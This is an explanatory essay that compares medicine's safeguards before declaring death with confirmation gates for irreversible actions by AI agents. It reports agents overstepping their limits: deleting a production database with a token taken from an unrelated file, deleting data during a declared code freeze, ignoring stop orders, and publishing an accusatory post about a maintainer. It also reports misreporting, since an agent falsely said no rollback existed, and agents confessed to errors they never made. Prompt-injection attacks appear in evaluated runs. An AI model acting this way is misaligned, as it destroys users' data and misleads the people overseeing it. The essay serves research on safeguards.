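# Confirmation and waiting periods before irreversible actions by AI agents: what medicine's rules for declaring death can teach

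## Why compare an AI agent's irreversible action with a declaration of death?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop, with little or no human direction at each step. Each request it sends to a program, such as to delete a file or send an email, is a tool call. Companies now give agents tools that make payments, finalize bookings and change customer records. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on safety checks for such agents, notes that a single mistaken call to tools like these can have irreversible consequences. An action is irreversible if the people responsible cannot undo its effects with the copies, rights and time they have. Whether deleting a file is irreversible therefore depends on whether they have a backup.

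Doctors have long faced a similar problem. Once a doctor declares a patient dead, surgeons may remove the heart and the family may bury or cremate the body. If the doctor was wrong, it is then too late to help the patient. Three safeguards reduce this risk. A waiting period sets a fixed minimum time between the judgement and the irreversible act it permits. Independent confirmation requires a second examiner to make a judgement without relying on the first. Separation of roles prevents anyone who gains from the act, such as a transplant team, from making the judgement that permits it. All three have rough counterparts in software, and the question is how much of their value remains when they are applied to an AI agent with access to a database.

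### A deletion, and the gate that might have held it

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one case, the instruction began with archiving a limited set of items and went on to a sweeping deletion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking, then reported success without mentioning that the deletion was permanent. The test's designers took the jump in scope as a strong sign that the instruction was a mistake, and thought a prudent agent would have asked for confirmation first. A program that receives a delete command runs it the same way whether or not anyone intended it.

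A gate is a check outside the agent that holds an action until some condition is met. The gate in *POLAR* sits between the agent and its tools and doesn't change the model's weights or prompts. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes, and the agents often gave in and undid correct work. One remedy was a gate that blocked deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited checkable evidence from the workspace or a user confirmed a second time. Across two models, the gate reduced over-correction by about 72%. The agents still confessed to errors they had not made, and did so more often than under a written rule that demanded evidence. The gate therefore improved their judgement less than the rule did, but it still prevented most of the damage. Similarly, the rules on declaring death do not depend on the first examiner being right.

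### What a declaration of death permits

US law recognizes two grounds for declaring death. The *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for state legislatures. Under it, a person is dead when circulatory and respiratory functions have irreversibly stopped, or when all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem, have irreversibly stopped. The first ground covers the vast majority of deaths. Doctors use the second, called brain death or death by neurologic criteria, when a machine is breathing for the patient, which hides the usual signs.

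Without a ventilator, the two routes would hardly differ. The brain stem drives breathing, while the heart makes its own beat and mainly needs oxygen. When the brain fails, breathing stops and the heart soon stops too. If the heart fails first, the brain follows within minutes. A ventilator keeps oxygen coming, so the heart can go on beating after the brain has failed. According to *Defining Death* (1981), a report to Congress and the White House by a US federal ethics body called the President's Commission, an adult's heart would usually keep beating for two to ten days after the whole brain had stopped for good.

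After the declaration, doctors can switch off the ventilator, surgeons can recover organs, and the family can hold a burial or cremation. Doctors also withdraw treatment from living patients who are dying, but other rules govern that, and the Commission left it out of its report. In the Commission's small hospital survey, doctors declared 36 comatose patients dead by brain criteria, and only six became donors, although organ recovery gets most of the public attention.

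### The structure the two cases share

In both settings, somebody makes a judgement, such as that a patient is dead or that a database is a spare copy. That judgement then permits an action that cannot be undone, even if the judgement is later revised.

The Commission called the determination of death itself "irrevocable", which treats the two steps as one. Two German cases in *Vom Scheintod zur Notfallmedizin*, a history of apparent death by Brandt and Artmeier-Brandt (2016), show that they are separate. In Hamburg in 1997, an ambulance crew took a 52-year-old woman for dead after an overdose of tablets, but the undertaker noticed in time that she was alive, and she survived. In Mettmann, near Düsseldorf, a doctor wrongly declared a 72-year-old nursing-home resident dead in 2002, and she died in the undertaker's cold room. The error was discovered only because she was due to be cremated,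 for which the rules require a second examination. That examination revealed the error but came too late to prevent the harm.

A check on an irreversible action can fail in two ways. It can allow an action that should have been stopped, or it can delay or refuse one that was correct. The first error usually does far more harm. Accordingly, the Commission said the tests for brain death should reduce mistaken findings that a patient is still alive, without adding any risk of declaring brain function gone when it remains or could return.

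Let *q* be the chance that the judgement is wrong, *L* the harm from a mistaken go-ahead and *D* the harm from a needless stop. Holding the act does less expected harm when *qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*, which is the same as *q* > *D*/(*D* + *L*). If, for illustration, *L* is a thousand times *D*, the threshold is about one in a thousand. A judge who is right 99 times in 100 should then not act alone, but 99 of every 100 holds on that judge's decisions will be needless.

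Those holds are costly in medicine too. The Commission's report recounts how a Florida medical examiner in the late 1970s got a judge to hold a special Sunday hearing at a hospital. He successfully argued that the family was having to pay $2,000 a day to keep a dead body in intensive care.

### From guarded mortuaries to the Harvard committee

Fear of being buried alive spread through Europe in the eighteenth century. In 1740 the anatomist Winslow argued that putrefaction was the only sure sign of death. His thesis ran to 14 pages, and as Wegner (2024) recounts in *… im Grabe aufgewacht …*, the physician Bruhier then padded it out with about 300 stories of the apparently dead, taken from sagas, legends and hearsay. The stories were poor evidence, but the fear had a basis, because medical examination of the dead was not yet compulsory and clergymen or mayors often judged whether someone was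 dead by holding a mirror to the mouth.

Doctors still divide the signs of death into uncertain and certain ones, much as Winslow did. Brandt and Artmeier-Brandt list a missing pulse, absent breathing, cold skin and fixed pupils as uncertain signs, which a living person can also show. Rigor mortis and dark patches on the skin, which appear 30 to 60 minutes after death, are certain signs. The certain signs come later, and transplant surgeons cannot wait for them because an organ that has begun to decay is useless.

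Germany built waiting mortuaries, where attendants watched bodies for signs of life before burial. The physician Christoph Wilhelm Hufeland published a plan in 1791, and Weimar opened the country's first waiting mortuary a year later. It held up to eight bodies in wicker baskets in a heated room. A watchman observed them through a window, and threads ran from their hands and feet to small bells. *Burying Alive*, a traveller's account from Munich printed in 1874, describes perhaps fifty bodies with a wire to each hand and watchers on duty day and night. The bodies were buried after "twice twenty-four hours". In Karlsruhe a bell line still ran from the bodies to the attendant's home in 1927, though Wegner found no record that a living person ever set off the city's alarm. Records from one city are not enough to determine how often the wait mattered, but they suggest that rescues were at best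 very rare.

Waiting also carried risks. *Waiting Mortuaries*, a British editorial of 1896, complained that families in crowded homes kept corpses among the living for days, partly because they feared premature burial. It also noted that a medical certificate gave only the presumed cause of death and left relatives to judge by common sense whether the person had died. The editorial called for proper mortuaries so that families could move a body out of the house early and still delay burial. According to the Commission, public fear finally eased because there was a better test for death, performed by a trained physician with a stethoscope.

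The ventilator reopened the question of when a person is dead. In 1959 French researchers described patients "beyond coma", who had no reflexes and no electrical activity in the brain while machines kept their bodies going. Heart transplants then raised doubt about whether donors were already dead when surgeons removed their hearts or whether the removal killed them, as the ethicist Robert Truog describes in the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). Early in 1968 Henry Beecher of Harvard Medical School persuaded his dean to set up a committee.

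Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), gave two reasons for a new criterion of death. One was the burden that hopeless cases placed on patients, families and hospitals short of beds; the other was controversy over obtaining organs. The committee asked for complete unresponsiveness, no movement or breathing (including three minutes with the respirator off) and no reflexes, with a flat electroencephalogram as confirmation where the equipment was available. All three safeguards appear in its few pages, in early forms:

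- Doctors were to repeat every test at least 24 hours later and find no change. Time magazine explained the delay by barbiturate poisoning, from which a patient may recover full brain function after 24 hours or more in deep coma. Since "or more" defeats a fixed wait, the committee also told doctors to rule out such drugs, and low body temperature, separately.
- The physician in charge was to consult one or more colleagues. These were doctors "directly involved in the case", so the second opinion was less independent than a fresh examiner's would be. The stated aim was to share responsibility and protect against later questions.
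- Physicians with no part in any later transplant were to declare the death. The committee's reason was modest: "to avoid any appearance of self-interest".

The committee also wanted death declared before anyone turned off the respirator. Otherwise, it reasoned, doctors would be turning it off while the patient was still alive under the law at the time.

Thirteen years later the Commission reported that no patient who met the Harvard criteria had ever regained any brain function, even with the respirator still running. If doctors switch the respirator off straight after the declaration, the outcome is the same whether the declaration was correct or mistaken, so they cannot use it to check their decision. The Commission also recorded complaints that the Harvard report had not been explicit enough about testing for breathing and excluding drugs, and that many people who were already dead could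 not maintain circulation for the 24 hours that the repeat tests required.

Kansas passed the first statute on brain death in 1970, and some twenty-five states followed with differing texts. The Uniform Determination of Death Act replaced the competing model statutes with one. Its drafters approved it in 1980, and the American Bar Association and the President's Commission endorsed it in 1981, the year usually given for the Act. Pope, in *Brain Death Statutes*, counts 40 of 56 US jurisdictions that have adopted it; the others have similar rules. The Act states what must be true for a person to be dead and leaves the tests to "accepted medical standards". The Commission thought it a mistake to write particular criteria into a statute. Because the Act contains none, doctors could later change their observation times without a new law.

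### Where the comparison is weak

Death is a single condition that researchers have studied in thousands of bodies, and they could check their tests for brain death against autopsies and the outcomes of patients who stayed on a respirator. Agents act on thousands of kinds of object, from calendar entries to production databases, and a test that suits one kind may be worthless for another. The gate in *POLAR* relies on a hand-written description of how each tool's effects can be reversed, and every new set of tools needs a new description.

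An agent also judges and acts in one step. A neurologist who declares a death does not perform the surgery that follows, and the handover to a surgeon leaves time for a delay or a check by someone else. An agent that concludes a folder is obsolete can issue the delete command in the same line of output, so any pause has to be built in. The number of actions makes this harder. The four acute-care centres for which the Commission had figures each saw two to four cases of total brain failure a month, and an agent can make that many tool calls in a minute.

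The judgements also differ in kind. A doctor declaring death judges the state of a body, while a second examiner of an agent's action often has to find out what a person meant. In the *AgentAbstain* case, the problem was in the instruction, and inspecting the items would not have shown whether the user really wanted them gone.

Unlike a doctor about to declare a patient dead, an engineer can often make a copy of a database before an agent touches it. If somebody has checked that the copy restores, deleting the database is reversible, and much of the case for medical caution no longer applies.

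## How do agents come to destroy things that cannot be restored?

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS believed it had backups, but the same tool call apparently deleted those too. The founder published a long account the next day and the hosting company later published its own, so readers can check several points in one against the other. Most other reports of agents destroying data rely on one person's posts.

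### PocketOS, April 2026

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup where developers test changes before customers see them. By that account, events went as follows:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.
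2. To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token also allowed every other operation on the account, including deletion. Crane had not known this and says that Railway gave no warning.
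4. The agent sent one request to delete the volume. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and ran the request at once.
5. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. It happened on Friday 24 April (AI Incident Database, *PocketOS*, 2026). Some coverage points to 25 April, but that is when Crane posted about it (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026).

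Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had restored the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's statement by Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway had a copy throughout, but Crane had no access to it and no recent copy of his own, so for him the loss was irreversible all weekend. Restoring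 the database on Monday did not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday.

The rescue also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. Another customer, who had accidentally wiped a database's contents without deleting its storage volume, later asked Railway for the same help in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. If the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume in place, PocketOS might have had only its three-month-old copy.

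Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same request directly, the deletion happened without that delay. The company knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume to the same kind of request on 13 April, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), also on the support forum, that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups.

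The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but conceded that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab has a point, because a token limited to the staging environment should have failed on a production volume. Crane has a point too, having wanted a token that could only manage domains. Railway describes its tokens by the part of an account they reach rather than by the operations they allow, apart from a separate login system for outside apps.

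Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the event and the agents tested in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* confessed to errors they had never made. The command itself is much better evidence. Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The credential mismatch and the unrelated file rest on Crane's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the data's recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

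### Replit, an inbox and some thinner reports

Both sides also confirmed that an earlier deletion happened. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent of Replit, an online coding platform. The app's test and live versions shared one database. SaaStr later admitted that this had never occurred to Lemkin's team. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as instructions in the chat, because Replit had no way to enforce one. When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

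The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes (quoted in The Stack, 2025), but the agent had no access to the documentation. Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Replit now keeps the production and development databases apart and connects agent sessions to the development database.

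In both cases, the data survived even though the owner had reason to think it was gone. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that was still recoverable.

Summer Yue's case rests on her own posts. Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her own computer and had tested it for weeks on a small practice inbox. In February 2026 she started using it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By her account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens earlier parts of a long conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. Her screenshot shows her telling the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued to issue commands. She couldn't stop it from her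 phone and had to run to the computer.

It is unclear how much mail Yue lost permanently. Goldman (2026) wrote that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt. The commands in the screenshot Willison describes refer to moving mail to the trash, and mail services usually let people restore messages from there for a while. Yue also blames compaction. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but she acknowledged that she might have missed something in a reply that Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes.

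Later reports have less evidence behind them. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The story seems to come from a single Reddit user. If the figures are right, the agent deleted more than 400 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to read even their names. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described a similar accident, in which a year of lecture notes also disappeared.

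Human error, not an AI agent, probably caused one widely reported loss. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, from the production company's server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) and *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) repeated the story. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error with no AI involved. TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story is told, but its investigation and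 named official are still stronger evidence than anonymous sources.

### How often agents exceed their authority

We cannot calculate how often incidents like these happen, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, had 44 entries, 25 of which involved deception as well as overreach.

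Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, came closer to measuring a rate with a controlled test. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, they collected 44 real cases of their own in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They rebuilt each case in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment with mock services. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to expand the set to 286 tasks in ten domains, including finance, travel and healthcare.

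Each task had an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the assignment. An agent exceeded its authority if it took any action on the list, even if no harm followed. In one task, the user asked for a diagnosis of a compilation error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. That run counted as both a completed task and a breach. The sandbox did not block the listed actions, since being able to delete a file is different from being allowed to delete it. The agent could always finish the task without taking any of these actions.

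The team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the records. A human independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

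Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents also exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, so success did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

The researchers also compared 91 matched pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. So there is little sign that agents were more careful when more was at stake. In another 87 pairs, ordinary pressures led to more breaches than malicious text planted where the agent would encounter it (23.5% against 17.6%). These pressures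 included vague instructions and approved procedures that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. There was no attacker in the PocketOS case either.

One run closely resembles the first half of that case. The user asked for a quarterly target figure that was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there before it ran out of steps.

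Zhang and colleagues make too strong a claim about everyday use when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorized. Every task in the study was based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task contains some pressure to do so again. In 118 of the 286 tasks, that pressure is malicious. The test could also miss breaches, because the judge checked only for the listed actions and each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns. The 19.2% figure is also not a rate of irreversible damage, because data loss is only one of ten kinds of direct harm in the study and 101 tasks involve no direct harm.

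Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The user was a simulation set up to always answer and to refuse anything outside the assignment, and the researchers warn against treating the difference as causal.

### Four kinds of error

An agent can act on the wrong target, or on the right target with a wrong belief about its state, such as whether a backup exists. It can also lose an instruction it was given, or do something nobody authorized. The PocketOS agent made at least two of these errors at once when it deleted a volume without permission after mistaking it for a different one.

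| Error | Case | What would have exposed it | Who had that information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong target | PocketOS: the volume held the live database | Which service was using the volume | Railway's platform and PocketOS's engineers |
| Wrong belief about the state | Replit: the agent reported that no rollback existed | The rollback instructions | Replit, in its documentation |
| Forgotten instruction | Yue's inbox: the order to wait was lost | The original message | Yue, and any saved copy of the chat |
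| Exceeded authority | PocketOS: the agent used a token meant for web domains | What the token was for | Crane |

A wrong target is often the easiest error for a machine to expose. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show what was stored there. Railway's platform ran the live service, so it could have displayed that service's name before deleting the volume. Crane suggests such a warning, but because an agent might ignore it, Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

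Facts about the state of a system can also be checked, but the owner may share the agent's mistake. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane evidently learned this only afterwards. If the agent had asked him for permission to delete the live database, he would surely have refused. If it had asked about a less important volume, he might have agreed, believing the backups were safe.

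Forgetting seems easy to prevent, since software can store an instruction outside the conversation and show it to the agent again, but an agent can also break a rule it can see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 81 incidents, uses the term "unfollowed constraints" for rules that users set beforehand and agents did not follow, which covers both failures. Lemkin's eleven warnings did not prevent the deletion. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange care for patients, agents read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs. They broke a permission rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs when they had not read it. The comparison is observational, but it suggests that a reminder would prevent only some of these errors.

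Software has more difficulty detecting when an agent exceeds its authority, because the action may be technically valid. PocketOS meant the token only for domains, but Railway had no record of this, and the token worked. Agents can also make this error without deleting anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent that proposed a change to a project, which the maintainer rejected because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its owner could take the post down but could not make readers forget it. To prevent such acts, someone has to limit the agent's permissions in advance or check with the person who gave it the task before it acts.

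The four kinds do not include mistakes in the instruction itself. Such a mistake probably led to the sweeping deletion in *AgentAbstain*, and only the user could have exposed it.

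## How can a system tell which actions cannot be undone?

A gate that held every tool call would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but it would also have stopped the agent each time it opened a file. A usable gate needs a list of the actions to hold, or a rule for recognizing them. An action's name is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Deleting a file does no lasting harm if a good copy exists, while a web search can reveal a secret if the agent includes it in the query.

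### Three requirements for exact restoration

An action is exactly restorable, according to Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, only if three things are true:

1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can write that state back with the access it already has, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

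The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement because only Railway could restore the data from its disaster backups. An audit log can meet the first requirement and still fail the other two, because recording a change doesn't enable anyone to reverse it.

The third requirement rules out actions that no backup can undo. If a company publishes a customer list by mistake, it can take the page down within a minute, but anyone who read it still knows what was there. In a business example from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't reverse the supplier's action, because the agent's software never performed that action and has no way to undo it.

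### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these requirements into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Committing a change in Git, a version-control program | Act, then notify |
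| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab, which may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

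When a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The class can also depend on the details of the call. A tool that edits files gets a high class by default, but a rule can lower it when the agent asks only for a preview of the edit. Such a rule has to recognize a specific harmless form of the call, not just check that obviously dangerous words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also trigger a function that changes something.

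The system puts any call it does not recognize in R4, since wrongly allowing an action usually does far more harm than needlessly stopping one. A copy of the prior state can lower an action to R1, but only once the gate has confirmation that the copy exists. A copy cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

Researchers disagree about the boundaries between the classes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes, which they trace to "sagas", a 1987 method for long database transactions that pairs each step with another that compensates for it. They count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible. Both can be right, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked salary list. A single label on the email tool therefore cannot classify every email correctly.

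Trofimov and Novikov doubt that a single scale is enough. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The action looks compensable because payments can usually be refunded, but the agent doesn't know whether the money left the account. If it pays again, it may pay twice, and if it issues a refund, it may refund a payment that never happened. The agent needs to know whether it can safely repeat the call, which is a separate property from whether the call can be undone.

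They also describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. It reserves a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, each within the budget but together over it. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A gate that only checked each booking against the budget would have let both through, while a gate that identified the flight as irreversible could have held it until the hotel price was settled.

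### What tools declare about themselves

The developer of each tool is the obvious candidate to assign these classes. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has let developers attach four hints to a tool. These indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a hint is missing, the application running the agent is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

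None of the four hints addresses reversibility directly. The Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones. On a literal reading, a tool that sends email is not destructive because it only adds something, even though nobody can take the email back. Deleting a file is destructive even when the file can be restored from a backup.

Hints can also be false or missing. A malicious developer can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, so under the protocol, applications should not trust hints from unknown sources. Honest developers may leave hints out, and coverage is uneven, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools and found the hints in wide use, but the hints describe single calls only coarsely and cannot fully express any of the capabilities a tool would need to rule out failures like the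 double payment or the stranded flight.

Even a correct hint usually changes nothing. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that run agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive had no effect under default settings, because the software asked for confirmation either on every such call or on none. This evidence suggests that hints rarely control confirmation prompts, though that may still be their most common use, as the protocol's blog says.

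The same study estimated what would happen if every application followed the protocol's cautious default and asked for approval unless a hint marked the tool as safe. It paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 end-user applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs currently run with no enforced approval. Under the cautious default, that share would fall to 5.4%, consisting of destructive tools whose hints wrongly marked them as safe. The default would also cause many needless stops. Among tools that the researchers' software had flagged as suspicious but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

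### Testing a registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi wrote their own labels instead of relying on hints. Their registry, drafted with AI assistance, covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It places 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between.

They found hints to compare for 481 of the tools. When they translated the hints into classes, 118 tools, about a quarter, got a different class from the one in the registry. Their gate asks for approval for tools classed R2 or higher, so its decision would change for only 61 of these. If the gate used the hints instead of the registry, it would let through 20 tools that it would otherwise hold, and hold 41 that it would otherwise let through.

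These figures measure disagreement and do not show which side is right. To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of its labels and rated 148 of them. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were stricter in 67 and were more lenient in six. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

Sufi's ratings matched 28 of 34 labels in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, Sufi agreed about one. An agent can use tools in the restorable class to change things without asking, so a tool wrongly placed there lets the agent act when it should have asked. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who performs the recovery and whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure. Some of the labels are probably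 wrong, and the researchers' own recovery experiments found an exception to the label for Git commits.

The researchers also ran the classifier over 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public tests to see which calls it would have held. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their gate would have held that action in all 29. A simple rule that holds every write call and passes every read call would have held it in 18.

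The extra 11 all come from one design choice. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could carry data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page is such a call, because an agent can put private information into the address it requests. With page fetches treated as ordinary reading, the gate's score fell back to 18, so the five classes alone did no better than the simple rule on these attacks. The design choice is sensible, and the MCP blog makes the same general point that a tool's danger depends on what else the agent has read and can reach in that session.

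The replay does not show that the gate would have prevented harm. Nobody was there to answer the requests for approval, and a hurried user might have approved the attacker's action along with the rest. A refused agent might also have found another route, which a recording cannot show. The 29 runs exclude 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not tie to a single action. All the recordings come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

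The number of approval requests also matters. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule would have. The agent had completed its task in 770 of these runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without a request.

### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

A program can try to work out how it would undo an action instead of looking up a label. The idea comes from automated planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Researchers also studied it separately in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues trained systems to return to their starting state and to avoid states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalized a system for making states unreachable. In 2021 Grinsztajn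 and colleagues trained a system to learn which of two situations tends to come first, since a change that only happens in one direction is probably irreversible. These methods need many attempts in a setting where failures do little harm, so a system cannot practice them on a company's live database.

*POLAR* needs no training. It combines its hand-written description of each tool with the current contents of the system. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR works backwards from the last step and looks for an inverse of each one. It then gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

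- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the description.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A partial remedy scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the share lost, for instance to a cancellation fee.
- A step that uses up something irreplaceable, or reaches someone outside, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the lowest score among its steps. POLAR refuses the change if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete inverse.

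Suppose an airline's agent wants to add a bag to a booking and then move the passenger to a later flight. The description lists the flight change as having a partial remedy, because the agent can rebook the old flight but somebody must pay the fare difference. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, numbers chosen here for illustration, that step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The agent can remove the extra bag from the same reservation, so that step scores 0.99. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.855, which is high enough for POLAR to allow the change. If the agent also wants to email the passenger a travel certificate, that step scores 0 because the email reaches an outsider. The whole sequence then scores 0, so POLAR refuses it and reports the email as the reason.

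An average would be a bad substitute for the weakest step. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0 average 0.891, which would pass.

POLAR never carries out the inverse it finds, so its score is only as accurate as the description. If the description had listed restoring a backup as a way to undo deleting a volume, POLAR would have approved the PocketOS deletion, unless the entry also required the backup to be stored elsewhere.

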